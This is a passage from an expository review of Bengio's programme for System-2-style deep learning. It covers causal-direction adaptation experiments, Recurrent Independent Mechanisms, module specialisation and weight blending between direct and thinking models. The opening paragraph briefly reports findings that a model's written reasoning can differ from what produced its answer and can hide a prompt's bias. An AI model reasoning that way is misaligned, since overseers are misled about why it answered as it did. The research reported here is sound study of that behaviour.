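Chuma and colleagues use this account to criticise Bengio's programme. They see his keynote as part of an effort to design machines around the popular moral that slow thinking should control fast thinking. In their view, a chain of thought is not a second system, because the same network produces both the steps and the answer. They cite evidence that a model's stated reasoning can differ from the process that produced its answer, and that when a biased prompt leads to an answer, the model can justify it without mentioning the bias. They also cite experiments in which step-by-step reasoning lowered models' accuracy on tasks, such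 as recognising faces, that people also do worse when they put their thoughts into words.

Chuma and colleagues propose a separate, exact memory that records each step, and two of the four work for a company that sells hardware based on it. The evidence they cite is a good reason not to treat a chain of thought as an audit. But Bengio's claim is mainly about what slow processing can compute, and they concede a good deal on that point. They say written steps do "real work" because models combine facts more reliably when the intermediate results are written out, which is close to what Bengio expects of a workspace. They also acknowledge that Goyal and Bengio treat most knowledge as impossible to put into words. The results on faces are more of a problem for Bengio's view, since they suggest that slow thinking helps only with some kinds of problem, whether or not the situation is new.

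### A dial between fast and slow

Yang and colleagues' experiments add evidence from inside language models. They took two versions of the same four-billion-parameter model, one trained to answer directly and the other to think at length, and blended their weights:

$$\Theta = \lambda\,\Theta_{\text{thinking}} + (1-\lambda)\,\Theta_{\text{direct}}$$

Here $\Theta$ stands for all of a model's weights, and $\lambda$ is a number between 0 and 1. Making the blends required no further training, and the blends were tested on five sets of mathematics problems.

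| Share of the thinking model ($\lambda$) | 0 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 78.4% | 81.0% | 85.3% | 89.9% | 88.2% |
| Text written, relative to the thinking model | 37.5% | 36% | 53% | 73% | 100% |

Accuracy rose gradually as $\lambda$ increased to 0.7, where the blend slightly outperformed the full thinking model while producing about a quarter less text. Yang and colleagues found that the network's internal state at the marker that opens its reasoning also changed gradually with $\lambda$. This suggests that the smooth average was not simply the result of sudden switches at a different value of $\lambda$ for each problem.

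In this model, fast and slow thinking look like settings of one mechanism. This is partly to be expected, because the two versions had almost the same weights to begin with, and it isn't evidence about brains. But it shows that engineers can get behavior like System 2's without building a second system. Bengio's remark that in a way "it's all system one", apart from a bottleneck, is compatible with this result.

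### How much of the psychology does Bengio need?

Goyal and Bengio say they aim to take inspiration from cognitive science. A design can work even if the theory that inspired it is wrong, and each of their inductive biases can be tested in a network without settling how people think. For example, whether a small workspace improves performance on changed data doesn't depend on whether Mercier and Sperber are right about the mind.

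But Bengio also uses the psychology as evidence, and for that purpose it matters whether it is true. He infers that slow thinking exists to cope with change partly from the example of a driver who stops chatting at a road block. This doesn't require two systems, since a single system could also give more attention to whatever is new. It is much less secure to infer that slow thinking also handles few items at a time, processes them in sequence and can be expressed in words. If reasoning evolved for argument, people may put their reasons into words mainly for the benefit of listeners.

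This bears on an assumption that Goyal and Bengio call perhaps the most influential in their paper, that the high-level variables people reason about generally correspond to words or phrases. Words that are good for persuading others may not be good for predicting what happens after a change. But words have to work for many speakers in many different situations, which is some reason to expect them to refer to stable things. Doubts about dual-process theory make the human example a weaker guide to which biases to try first, but they don't change the results of trying them.

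### Where the views disagree about facts

Much of the dispute over terminology disappears when each side has to predict how a network will perform after the distribution changes. Four disagreements remain, and the evidence might not favour the same side on all four.

| Question of fact | What Bengio's argument predicts | What a rival could expect |
|---|---|---|
| Does causal structure help? | A learner that has the causal direction right needs fewer examples after an intervention | With enough varied data, the advantage becomes too small to matter (scale) |
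| Do modules help? | Separate modules with a narrow channel between them cope better with changed data than an ordinary network does | The gain shrinks as networks and datasets grow (scale), or learned modules remain unreliable without explicit rules (symbols) |
| Do methods that seek recombination or stability help? | Training aimed directly at these properties beats ordinary training | Ordinary training on more varied data does as well (scale), or new combinations need explicit variables (symbols) |
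| Is trained reasoning enough? | Without further inductive biases, it remains less robust than human reasoning when the situation changes | It becomes robust with more training (scale), or it helps only where the useful steps can be put into words (doubts about two systems) |

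## Does a model with the right causal direction adapt faster?

The disagreement about causal structure is the easiest of the four to test, because two variables are enough. *A Meta-Transfer Objective for Learning to Disentangle Causal Mechanisms* (Bengio, Deleu and colleagues, 2019) compares two models that differ only in which variable they treat as the cause. The experiment is the most direct test of the localised change hypothesis, the assumption that most changes in distribution alter only one or a few mechanisms.

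### Nine numbers against ninety-nine

Let $A$ and $B$ be variables that can each take $N$ values, and let $A$ cause $B$. The correct model stores two tables of probabilities, $P(A)$ and $P(B\mid A)$. The reversed model stores $P(B)$ and $P(A\mid B)$. Suppose that in $n$ training examples $A$ takes its $i$-th value $n_i$ times, $B$ takes its $j$-th value $n_j$ times, and the two occur together $n_{ij}$ times. Each model's best estimate of how often the pair occurs is then

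$$\frac{n_i}{n}\cdot\frac{n_{ij}}{n_i}=\frac{n_{ij}}{n}=\frac{n_j}{n}\cdot\frac{n_{ij}}{n_j}$$

The correct model computes the left side and the reversed model computes the right side, so no amount of data from this one distribution can distinguish them, as with altitude and temperature.

Now $P(A)$ changes while $P(B\mid A)$ stays the same, as when a learner moves from the hilly invented country to the flat one. With $N=10$, a distribution over ten values has nine free numbers, because the ten probabilities must add up to one. The correct model has to relearn only the nine for $P(A)$. The reversed model has to relearn nine for $P(B)$ and ninety for the ten rows of $P(A\mid B)$. In general, the correct model has to relearn $N-1$ numbers and the reversed model $N^2-1$.

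Nobody tells the correct model which table to leave alone, and it doesn't need to be told. In ordinary training, each example pushes the parameters in the direction that would have made that example more probable. This push is called the gradient. Bengio and colleagues' Proposition 1 states that the expected gradient on a mechanism is zero under three conditions: the model has the right direct causes for it, learned it correctly in training, and the mechanism itself did not change. The proof rests on one identity:

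$$\sum_b P_\theta(b\mid a)\,\frac{\partial}{\partial\theta}\log P_\theta(b\mid a)=\frac{\partial}{\partial\theta}\sum_b P_\theta(b\mid a)=\frac{\partial}{\partial\theta}\,1=0$$

If a model has learned that 90% of high stations are cold, each cold high station raises this estimate slightly and each warm one lowers it, and at 90% these updates cancel on average. They still cancel however rare high stations become. In the reversed model, a change in $P(A)$ alters the correct values in both tables, so the updates no longer cancel. The proposition applies to each mechanism separately, so a learner that has only part of a larger causal graph right still gets part of the benefit.

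The pushes cancel only on average, so a few unlucky examples can still disturb a table that was correct. Concluding that fewer parameters means fewer examples takes a further step, which turned out to be the weak one. Bengio and colleagues base it on a standard result that the number of examples a learner needs grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters it has to fit.

### Ten thousand runs

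Bengio and colleagues drew 100 training distributions at random with $N=10$, and 100 new versions of $P(A)$ for each. In each of the resulting 10,000 runs, both models started fully trained and then updated their parameters after every example from the new distribution, with the same learning rate. After each update, the researchers scored the models on 10,000 further examples.

The model with the correct causal direction adapted faster. Its advantage was greatest within the first 10 to 20 examples and then disappeared, since with enough data either model can learn the new distribution completely. This is consistent with Goyal and Bengio's claim, which was about needing few examples, but the advantage would be easy to miss in an experiment with plenty of new data.

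### Turning speed into a training signal

If the correct model adapts faster, fast adaptation is evidence that a model is correct. Bengio and colleagues used this idea to build a learning method with the two loops of meta-learning. The inner loop adapts both models to a short episode of examples from a changed distribution. The outer loop maintains a belief that $A$ causes $B$, written $\sigma(\gamma)=1/(1+e^{-\gamma})$, which is between 0 and 1.

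Let $L_A$ be the product of the probabilities that the model with $A$ as the cause gave to each example just before learning from it, and $L_B$ the same product for the model with $B$ as the cause. A model that adapts quickly gives the later examples higher probabilities, so its product is larger. The outer loop minimises the regret

$$\mathcal{R}=-\log\big[\sigma(\gamma)\,L_A+(1-\sigma(\gamma))\,L_B\big]$$

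whose gradient is

$$\frac{\partial\mathcal{R}}{\partial\gamma}=\sigma(\gamma)-\sigma(\gamma+\Delta),\qquad \Delta=\log L_A-\log L_B$$

Suppose the belief starts at 50%, so $\gamma=0$, and in one episode the correct model gives the examples a joint probability about 7.4 times as high as the reversed model does. Then $\Delta=2$ and $\sigma(2)=0.88$, which is the belief Bayes' rule gives after this episode. The gradient is $0.50-0.88=-0.38$, so a step downhill raises $\gamma$. Many short episodes are more useful than one long one, because the two models differ mainly at the start of an episode. In the experiments, the belief converged to the correct answer within 500 episodes, both for variables with 10 values and for those with 100.

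Bengio and colleagues also tried the method on variables the learner couldn't see directly. They mixed $A$ and $B$ by rotating them through 45 degrees, and the learner successfully found both the causal direction and the rotation that undid the mixing. But they call this encoder the simplest possible one. Its only adjustable number was the angle, so it was far simpler than an encoder for camera images would need to be.

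### When the mechanism itself changes

In all of these experiments the researchers changed only the cause. They write that they did this "to make the case stronger", and that the advantage would have been smaller if $P(B\mid A)$ had changed. By their own method of counting, it would almost have vanished, because the correct model would have to relearn 90 numbers (ten rows of nine) and the reversed model 99. This matters for the wider argument because some of Bengio's favourite examples involve a change in $P(B\mid A)$. When a driver arrives in London, for instance, the rule connecting the situation to the right action changes.

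Le Priol, Bengio and colleagues (2020), in *An Analysis of the Adaptation Speed of Causal Models*, looked for a proper theory and found that counting parameters isn't one. The usual guarantees for gradient-based training don't depend on how many parameters have to change. They depend on how far the parameters have to move in total, measured by

$$\delta=\lVert\theta^{(0)}-\theta^{*}\rVert^2$$

where $\theta^{(0)}$ are the parameters before the change and $\theta^{*}$ the best ones after it. The parameters here are logarithms of probabilities, up to a constant. When the cause changes, Le Priol and colleagues proved that the reversed model's distance is at least $N$ times the correct model's.

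The weather stations show why. From the hilly country to the flat one, the odds that a station is high fall ninefold, from 1:1 to 1:9. They fall by the same factor among cold stations, from 9:2 to 1:2, and among the others, from 1:8 to 1:72. The correct model has to make this change only once, while the reversed model has to make it in both rows of its table and also revise the share of cold stations. The reversed model's distance is 5.5, compared with 2.4 for the correct model.

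Le Priol and colleagues then simulated an intervention that sets the effect without regard to the cause, as if heaters kept the weather stations at temperatures unrelated to their altitude. The parameter count still slightly favours the correct model, but the reversed model adapted faster when probabilities were drawn as in the 2019 experiment. This is because the correct model has to change every row of $P(B\mid A)$ to the new distribution of $B$, while the reversed model stores that distribution once, in $P(B)$, and otherwise only has to remove the old connection between the variables. The correct model keeps an advantage only if the new distribution of $B$ is close enough to a point that depends on the old probabilities. In the paper's abstract, Bengio and his co-authors describe such cases as "falsifying the initial hypothesis".

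A third kind of change fits the counting argument even less well. Suppose only one row of $P(B\mid A)$ changes, such as the chance of cold at one altitude. This is as local as a change to the mechanism can be, and with $N=10$ the count is again 9 parameters against 99. Yet Le Priol and colleagues found no significant advantage for the correct model, because the two distances are about the same size.

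The 2019 experiment also had a flaw in how it drew its random probabilities. The effect's distribution is an average over many random rows, so it tends to be more even than the cause's. With ten values per variable, someone who guessed that the more evenly distributed variable was the effect would be wrong about one time in a thousand, without seeing any intervention. When Le Priol and colleagues repeated the tests with a sampling method that removes this clue, the correct model had only a slight lead after a change in the cause.

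| What changes | Numbers to relearn, correct against reversed ($N=10$) | Faster with the 2019 sampling | Faster with the clue removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| $P(A)$, the cause | 9 against 99 | Correct model | Correct model, slightly |
| $B$, set regardless of $A$ | 90 against 99 | Reversed model | Neither |
| One row of $P(B\mid A)$ | 9 against 99 | No significant difference | No significant difference |

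The simulations behind the table used variables with 20 values. With the 2019 sampling, the correct model still did better when results were averaged over equal numbers of changes to the cause and to the effect, because it gained more when the cause changed than it lost when the effect changed. With the clue removed, the average showed no difference between the models, because the errors after changes to the effect were about ten times larger and dominated the average. For continuous variables with bell-shaped distributions, the correct model had a small lead when the cause changed and none when the effect did.

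*Adaptation Speed Analysis for Fairness-aware Causal Models*, a 2023 extension of this analysis, adds a sensitive variable, such as a person's sex, to the cause and the effect. If only the distribution of that variable changes, the two models adapt equally fast, since both store that distribution separately. Other changes can favour either model. So the right causal direction often helps, sometimes a lot, but whether it does depends on what changed, which a learner in a new situation usually doesn't know.

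### Checking what still works

Checking which model's old table still predicts well after the distribution changes is simpler than waiting to see which model recovers faster. When $P(A)$ changes, the old table for $P(B\mid A)$ is still right, but the old table for $P(A\mid B)$ is wrong. Li, Hestness and colleagues (2022), in *Efficiently Disentangle Causal Representations*, measure how much each table's average loss rises from the old data to the new, and pick the direction with the smaller rise.

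In 100 repetitions of the ten-value experiment, this method found the right direction every time within 3 iterations. The method based on adaptation speed needed 33, and in its first few iterations it was wrong more often than right. Li and colleagues suggest that the reversed model may adapt faster at the very beginning because it has more parameters to update.

The shortcut can fail because a table's loss may rise either when the table has become wrong or when the new cases are harder to predict. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the score is biased, though it always picked the right direction in their tests. They illustrate their assumption with altitude and temperature, but the score fails for those variables in the two invented countries. When a learner predicts cold from altitude, the average loss (in natural logarithms) rises from 0.41 to 0.48, because the flat country has more low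 stations, where cold is harder to predict than at high ones. When it predicts altitude from cold, the loss rises only from 0.42 to 0.43. The score would therefore point to temperature as the cause of altitude, although $P(\text{cold}\mid\text{altitude})$ is the same in both countries. Comparing the probabilities themselves before and after the change would give the right answer here, though Li and colleagues describe this alternative as more laborious.

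Like the 2019 method, both versions assume that $P(B\mid A)$ doesn't change. If it does, neither table remains correct, and either model can adapt faster.

### From two variables to dozens

Two variables allow two directions. Three variables allow 25 causal graphs without loops, and thirteen allow more than $10^{31}$. Ke, Bilaniuk and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Neural Causal Models from Unknown Interventions*, say that the two-variable method can't scale beyond trivial graphs, since it models every possible set of causes separately. Bengio is an author of both papers. Ke and colleagues instead keep a separate belief about each possible arrow and repeat three phases:

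1. They draw graphs at random according to the current beliefs and train one small network per variable on data without interventions.
2. Somebody else changes one variable's mechanism, without telling the learner which. The learner guesses that it is the variable its networks now predict worst, and then scores a number of graphs by how well they predict all the other variables.
3. They strengthen the belief in arrows that appear in high-scoring graphs and weaken the belief in the rest.

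The scoring phase involves no adaptation. Like Li and colleagues' method, it rewards a graph whose unchanged mechanisms still predict well. The extension to larger graphs therefore keeps Proposition 1's idea that correct mechanisms stay correct when something else changes, but drops the comparison of how fast two learners adapt.

The method worked well on simulated data. Even in the worst of five runs, it recovered several 13-variable graphs with no wrong arrows. On the densest possible graph, where all 78 pairs of variables are connected, it made 7 errors, compared with 16 for the best competing method. The learner correctly guessed which variable had changed 95% of the time with three variables, but 71% of the time with eight, where chance would give 12.5%.

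Ke and colleagues also report results on "real-world datasets", which a computer generates from published networks, such as one for lung disease and one for signalling between proteins. The method made no errors on the eight-variable lung network and 6 on the eleven-variable protein network, where the best competitor made 17. On a 37-variable network, the researchers supplied 6 of the 46 arrows, and the method found 37 of the other 40. On a 48-variable network, they supplied 34 of the 84 arrows, and it found 45 of the other 50. The data had none of the unmeasured causes that complicate real measurements, and each intervention altered exactly one variable and ended before the next began. The simulator therefore guaranteed that the localised change hypothesis held, so the results show how to exploit local changes but not how common they are.

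*MetaCaDI* (Ong, Chikahara and Iwata, 2025) learns one causal graph from many environments, then identifies which variables were altered in a new environment. It can do this from as few as three examples, where earlier methods did no better than chance. This supports the bit-counting argument from Bengio's keynote, at least for a learner that already has the graph. The data were again synthetic, including simulated gene activity, and the method needs examples already sorted by environment.

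### Is it the direction or the sparsity?

In a graph of many variables, a causal model differs from an ordinary network because its arrows point from cause to effect and each variable has only a few inputs. Scherrer, Goyal and colleagues (2022), in *On the Generalization and Adaption Performance of Causal Models*, separated these two properties in graphs of 10 and 20 variables. Every model consisted of one small network per variable, and the models differed in which other variables each network took as inputs. Some used all of them, some only the variable's direct causes, some only its direct effects, and some both direct causes and direct effects.

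After an intervention absent from training, models with restricted inputs adapted considerably faster than models given all the inputs. Among the restricted models, those given only causes were just slightly faster than the others. Most of the gain in speed therefore came from having few, relevant inputs, and little from having the right causal direction. However, the researchers took the restricted inputs from the true graph, so the experiment doesn't show that any sparse network would do as well.

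Causal direction mattered more before the networks adapted. Networks that saw both causes and effects had the best average score, since effects are informative. But when someone altered a variable, these networks could fail badly at predicting its causes, much as a person might wrongly infer rain from open umbrellas in a shop display. Networks that saw only causes were unaffected. Scherrer and colleagues found this difference only when they scored different groups of variables separately, because it didn't show in the average.

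They also found some support for the view that data can replace structure. Without adaptation, the causal models' advantage over unrestricted networks was largest with about a hundred training examples. More data from the same source improved average scores, and by a thousand examples all the models had similar averages. Even then, the unrestricted networks adapted more slowly and were more likely to fail on the causes of an altered variable.

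### Images and traffic

A robot that receives only pixels has to learn the variables itself. In *Variational Causal Dynamics*, Lei, Schölkopf and Posner (2022) trained a world model, a network that predicts what an environment will do next, on simulated images from several altered versions of one environment. The network learned its own variables, a sparse graph connecting them, and which mechanisms differed between versions. In a new version, it could identify the altered mechanisms from a few observations and relearn only those. The method assumes that the relation between the variables and the image never changes, so it would not cover a new camera or new lighting.

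The same three researchers later used a Transformer in *SPARTAN* (Lei, Schölkopf and Posner, 2024). They observe that a single graph for a whole environment is nearly useless because, for example, any car can affect any other car at some point. Their model therefore builds a new graph at each moment. It connects two billiard balls when they are about to collide, but not when they are far apart. Training removes as many connections as it can without making predictions worse than those of a fully connected network.

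SPARTAN adapts by keeping its weights fixed and adjusting only a short list of numbers that describes how the new environment differs from the usual one. Lei and colleagues tested the model on two simulated environments, one of them a version of the video game Pong, and on a dataset of traffic movements. They report that it matched the accuracy of existing models, adapted significantly better from few examples, and was more robust when they removed irrelevant objects from a scene. These tests are considerably closer to an agent's situation than tables of ten values, but the model still relies on a separate system to divide the scene into objects, and on training environments that somebody has already altered and labelled.

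*Beyond Invariance* (2026) addresses a related problem in learning from several types of data at once. Its method measures how much each underlying factor has shifted and whether the shift affects the prediction, and uses this to determine which shifts to suppress and which to preserve. The paper argues that existing methods mostly don't make this distinction.

The world models can't show whether a model with the right causal direction adapts faster, however. They predict the next moment from the current one, so time already determines which way the arrows point, and there is no reversed model to compare with the correct one. They do test whether having few connections and keeping changes local helps. Scherrer and colleagues also found that most of the gain in speed came from these two properties.

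## Do modular networks generalise better?

In Scherrer and colleagues' experiment, having only a few relevant inputs helped networks adapt, but the researchers chose those inputs using the true causal graph. A robot has no such graph and would have to learn which parts of its knowledge belong together. *Recurrent Independent Mechanisms* (Goyal, Lamb and colleagues, 2019) introduces a network meant to learn these groupings from data. Bengio and Schölkopf jointly supervised the work.

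The design assumes that the world consists of mostly separate processes. Two balls on a table, for example, affect each other only when they collide. If a network has a module for each ball, a change to one ball should not disrupt what the network has learned about the other. An ordinary recurrent network is built on the opposite assumption, since all its units can influence each other at every step. To keep six processes fully separate, training would have to set five-sixths of these connections to exactly zero.

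### One step in four stages

A typical network of this kind, known as RIMs for short, has six modules of 100 units each. Every module is a small recurrent network with its own weights. At each moment, the network goes through four stages:

1. Each module forms a query from its current state and uses attention to read from the input. The input includes an extra "null" element made of zeros, which a module can attend to when nothing else is relevant to it.
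2. The modules that pay the least attention to the null element become active. Their number is fixed in advance, for example at four out of six.
3. Each active module updates its own state from what it has read. The other modules keep their states exactly as they were.
4. The active modules use attention again to read from all the modules, including the inactive ones, which may hold useful information from earlier.

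Write $h_k$ for the state of module $k$, $a_k$ for what it read from the input, and $D_k$ for its own update rule. The third stage is then

$$\tilde h_k=\begin{cases}D_k(h_k,a_k)&\text{if module }k\text{ is active}\\ h_k&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The second line matters for memory. If an ordinary network retains 99% of a stored signal at each step, it has 61% left after 50 steps and 13% after 200. An inactive module retains the whole signal for as long as it stays inactive.

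### Longer delays and larger digits

Goyal and colleagues tested this with a copying task. The network reads ten random digits followed by a run of blanks, then has to reproduce the digits. There were 50 blanks in training and 200 in the test. All the networks learned the training version perfectly. With the longer delay, four versions of RIMs still had an error of 0.00, compared with 0.54 for a Transformer and 3.56 and 4.32 for two LSTMs. If these errors are averages per digit in natural logarithms, as is usual, guessing evenly among the nine possible digits would score 2.2. In that case, the LSTMs did worse than guessing because they gave high probabilities to wrong digits.

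In the second test, the networks had to recognise handwritten digits after reading each image one pixel at a time. The training images measured 14 by 14 pixels, and the test images were larger. A 24 by 24 image has 576 pixels, compared with 196 in a training image.

| Network | 16 × 16 | 19 × 19 | 24 × 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RIMs, 4 of 6 modules active | 90.0% | 73.4% | 38.1% |
| RIMs, 5 of 6 active | 88.3% | 43.1% | 22.1% |
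| RIMs, all 6 active | 85.5% | 56.2% | 30.9% |
| LSTM, 600 units | 84.5% | 52.2% | 21.9% |
| Relational memory core, a recurrent network with attention | 89.6% | 54.2% | 27.8% |
| Differentiable neural computer, a network with external memory | 87.2% | 44.1% | 19.8% |
| Transformer | 91.2% | 51.6% | 22.9% |

The best version of RIMs has a clear lead on the larger images, although 38.1% is a poor score for a task where guessing gets about 10%. The result depends heavily on how many modules are active. RIMs did no better than the ordinary networks with five active modules, but did better with all six, when no selection takes place, than with five. If selection fully explained the result, the score should have fallen steadily as more modules became active. The figures are averages over only three runs, so some of this may be chance.

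An engineer might not know which setting to choose before the change occurs. Here, choosing by the scores on the slightly enlarged 16 by 16 images would have led to the right version of RIMs. But the Transformer did better than every version of RIMs on those images, and then did much worse on the largest ones.

### Balls, distractors and a noisy robot

In another experiment, networks received 15 frames of bouncing balls and predicted the next 35. RIMs trained on four balls predicted the movements of six to eight balls substantially better than an LSTM did, and the same was true when the networks were trained on six to eight balls and tested on four. Doubling the LSTM from 256 to 512 units made little difference, so the gap wasn't mainly due to capacity.

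The network's good predictions don't prove that each module learned to follow one ball. Goyal and colleagues tested for this division of labour by giving each module its own strip of the picture. Early in training, the active modules largely matched the strips where the balls were. The match weakened later, perhaps because a network that can predict a ball's path doesn't need to keep attending to it.

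Goyal and colleagues also trained agents to fetch a particular object in a grid world with other objects as distractors. RIMs succeeded every time with familiar distractors, while an LSTM performed poorly. With new kinds of distractor, RIMs sometimes failed but still did far better than the LSTM.

A less prominent experiment gives the best evidence that selecting which modules are active can itself help. Networks learned to control a simulated running robot by imitating an expert, and the researchers then disturbed the robot's joints. The LSTM's reward fell from 5,400 to 2,500. The reward for RIMs with three of six modules active fell only from 5,300 to 3,800, but with all six active it fell from 5,500 to 2,700, almost as large a drop as the LSTM's.

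The results on Atari video games do not test RIMs on a changed distribution, because the agents played the same games in training and testing. Replacing an LSTM with RIMs raised the score in Demon Attack from about 26,000 to 230,000, for example, but lowered it in Kangaroo from 13,000 to 1,800. Goyal and colleagues argue that an agent's data change as it gets better at a game, so robustness to change should help it learn. This may explain the higher scores, but so could better memory or easier optimisation.

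All these tasks are small, and most of the changes are of the same mild kind: a longer wait, a bigger picture or more balls. The balls still obey the same physics. None of these experiments changes a rule and then tests whether only one module has to relearn.

### Which part of the design does the work?

The network has attention as well as modules, so Goyal and colleagues removed parts of it and repeated the copying task. Without communication between modules, the error after the longer delay ranged from 0.56 to 5.0, and many of these networks failed even at the delay used in training. With communication but without selective reading of the input, the error with six modules was 0.7.

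In the same set of results, a network with just one module of 512 units had an error of 0.2, far lower than that of the LSTM with 600 units. Goyal and colleagues note that a single module differs from an LSTM because it can still use attention to refer to itself. Much of the advantage over LSTMs on this task therefore seems not to come from having several modules. The full design was still better, with errors at or near zero for many different numbers of modules, as long as roughly 30% to 70% of them were active.

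### Collapse and specialisation

The bouncing balls also show why it is hard to tell whether modules have specialised: nobody knows exactly which processes a good network should separate. Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022), in *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?*, avoided this problem by generating data from rules they had chosen themselves. In the simplest version, a computer draws two random numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and one of $R$ rules. If it draws rule $c$, the correct answer is

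$$y=\alpha_c x_1+\beta_c x_2$$

One rule might add the two numbers, and another might subtract twice the second from the first. The network receives both numbers and a label that identifies the rule. Ideally, each module would learn one rule. Mittal and colleagues also designed versions for attention and recurrent networks, varied the number of rules from 2 to 32, and trained about 20,000 models of four types:

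| Type of model | How it decides which module to use |
|---|---|
| Monolithic | It has only one large network |
| Modular | It learns to decide from the numbers and the rule label |
| Modular, label only | It learns to decide from the rule label alone |
| Ideal | The researchers assign one module to each rule |

Two things can go wrong. Collapse means that some modules are hardly used. With as many modules as rules, and all rules equally common, one measure of it is

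$$C=1-R\,\min_m p(m)$$

where $p(m)$ is module $m$'s share of the work. Poor specialisation means that a module's activity reveals little about which rule applies. Mittal and colleagues measure this by

$$S=1-\frac{I(m;r)}{\log R}$$

where $I(m;r)$, the mutual information, is the amount that knowing the module tells you about the rule. Both measures are 0 in the ideal case and 1 in the worst.

Suppose there are four rules and four modules. Two modules handle one rule each, a third handles the other two, and the fourth is never used. Then $C=1$ because a module is idle, while $S=0.25$ because the rule can usually be identified from the active module. A network that picked modules at random would use them all equally, so $C=0$, but $S=1$ because the choice would not depend on the rule. A network can therefore keep every module busy without any of them specialising in a rule.

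The ideal models did best in most comparisons, on both familiar and changed data, and their advantage was largest when there were many rules. Models that had to learn the division of labour generally beat monolithic ones, but often only by a small margin. With few rules, monolithic models were about as good and sometimes better. Collapse and poor specialisation both got worse as the number of rules increased, although a good division of labour would have helped most when there were many rules.

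Selecting modules from the rule label alone helped somewhat but didn't solve the problem. The label contained all the information needed for the selection and nothing irrelevant, yet ordinary training still failed to find the ideal arrangement. Mittal and colleagues conclude that modular networks need further inductive biases, such as better ways to assign work to modules or a penalty for leaving some unused.

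This is a significant concession, since Bengio co-wrote the paper. It resembles He and Wu's finding about the workspace, that building a structure into a network doesn't ensure that the network will learn to use it. But the experiment may understate what modules can do. Every training step used newly generated data, in unlimited supply, whereas Goyal and Bengio expected their inductive biases to help most when data are scarce. The changes to the data were also simple, either more widely spread numbers or sequences of a different length. The experiment didn't test whether modular models adapt faster when only one rule changes.

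### Why a module has to see the right things

In *On the Specialization of Neural Modules*, Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2024) give a mathematical reason for the difficulty. They studied linear networks, which are simple enough to analyse exactly, using objects with features such as size, shape and colour. Three features with two values each give eight possible objects. Each object also has a unique label, like a serial number.

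A network could learn what to do with each feature, or it could learn a separate response for each serial number. Both work on the training data, but a network that relies on serial numbers must see all eight objects, while one that relies only on features needs only three, as long as none is redundant. Three objects chosen at random are enough 57% of the time, and four are enough 91% of the time.

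Jarvis and colleagues proved that an undivided network trained in the usual way never learns a purely feature-based solution to these problems, even though one exists. The serial numbers are also correlated with the right answers, so the network learns to use both features and serial numbers. Dividing the network by output removes some of this mixing. Only a network that also separates the inputs, so that one module never sees the serial numbers, learns to use features alone.

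They give the example of a module that is supposed to recognise red. If many of its red pictures show a Ferrari logo, it will partly learn to recognise the logo. When someone later asks the network to find a red ball, the module will look for the wrong thing.

The proof's standard is strict: a network fails if the serial numbers have any influence. Jarvis and colleagues therefore also tested a more realistic network on rows of three handwritten digits. It had to identify each digit separately and name the whole number as one of a thousand categories. When the two tasks used the same layers, learning the thousand categories interfered with recognising the digits. When each task had its own layers, with half as many filters, the network recognised the individual digits almost perfectly in new images, but naming the whole number still generalised badly.

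As with Mittal and colleagues' ideal models, the right division helped, but people had to supply it. Jarvis and colleagues also say that RIMs modules become coupled, meaning each works reliably only alongside the modules it trained with. If so, RIMs falls short of one of its main aims, which is to have parts that a network can recombine.

### A network that learns addition twice

Recombining knowledge also requires using the same part more than once. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, examined whether ordinary networks reuse parts this way. They trained a network, froze its weights, and searched for the smallest set of weights that could still perform one part of the task. Removing that set shows which other parts of the task depend on it.

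Networks that learned to add and multiply used largely different weights for the two operations, at least in their middle layers, so some separation arises without anyone designing it. In the next experiment, a network received four numbers, $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$, and had to calculate $a+b$ and $c+d$, keeping only the last two digits of each sum. An efficient network would learn addition once and use it for both pairs.

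| Accuracy of the LSTM | On $a+b$ | On $c+d$ |
|---|---|---|
| Complete network | 100% | 100% |
| Without the weights needed for $a+b$ | 2% | 100% |
| Without the weights needed for $c+d$ | 99% | 2% |

The network had learned addition twice, whether the researchers presented the two pairs of numbers together or one after the other. Whether two calculations shared weights depended more on whether they used the same inputs and outputs than on whether they were the same operation.

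This duplication wastes data, since training on one pair doesn't improve the other. It also makes generalisation worse. If $a$ and $b$ were always small in training while $c$ and $d$ covered the full range, a network with one shared adder could handle large values of $a$, but a network with two adders might not. Csordás and colleagues found a similar problem in networks trained on school mathematics. These networks used extra weights for harder problems even when the same rules applied to easier ones.

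They suggest that the cause is routing, or getting information to the part that can process it. In an ordinary network, the same weights have to both move and transform information, and learning a second adder may be easier than bringing the second pair of numbers to the first adder. This is an argument for Bengio's use of attention, which gives a network a separate way to route information, so that one module can in principle serve many inputs. Evidence from Mittal and colleagues suggests that this routing is still hard to learn.

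### Slower attention and a shared vocabulary

Two follow-ups from Bengio's group tried to improve how modules work together. In *Fast and Slow Learning of Recurrent Independent Mechanisms*, Madan, Ke and colleagues (2021) trained the modules and the attention between them at different speeds. A fast loop updates only the active modules, while a slow loop, covering stretches of experience four times as long, updates the attention.

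They trained agents to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal, and then moved them to larger rooms without further training.

| Success rate | Larger rooms | Much larger rooms |
|---|---|---|
| RIMs with two speeds | 100% | 47% |
| LSTM | 100% | 19% |
| Ordinary RIMs | 89% | 2% |

The two-speed version did much better than the others in the hardest rooms, which supports Goyal and Bengio's proposal to learn stable and volatile knowledge at different rates. But ordinary RIMs, which have the same kind of modules, did worse than the LSTM, so in this test modules alone made generalisation worse and the improvement came from the training method. Madan and colleagues also improved an LSTM's learning by training it at two speeds, so the benefit isn't limited to modular networks.

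Performance dropped when the researchers reversed the roles, so that the attention changed quickly and the modules slowly. Just giving the attention a lower learning rate didn't work either. Goyal and Bengio had expected most mechanisms to be stable, but here it was more useful to keep stable the knowledge of when to use each module.

In RIMs, the messages between modules are lists of numbers that can take any values, so a module may receive messages unlike any it received in training. In *Discrete-Valued Neural Communication*, Liu, Lamb and colleagues (2021) instead give all the modules a shared codebook, a learned set of standard patterns. The network cuts each message into pieces and replaces each piece with the most similar pattern in the codebook. With 30 patterns and 15 pieces per message, about $10^{22}$ messages are still possible, but each consists of familiar parts. Liu and colleagues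 compare this to human language, where two people can both use the word "cat" despite having known different cats.

The codebook clearly improved the results of RIMs on an adding task when the length of a delay changed. The improvement was more moderate on digit images of a new size. The codebook also helped graph networks, which represent objects and the relations between them, when they were trained with five objects and then tested on predicting the movements of two or three.

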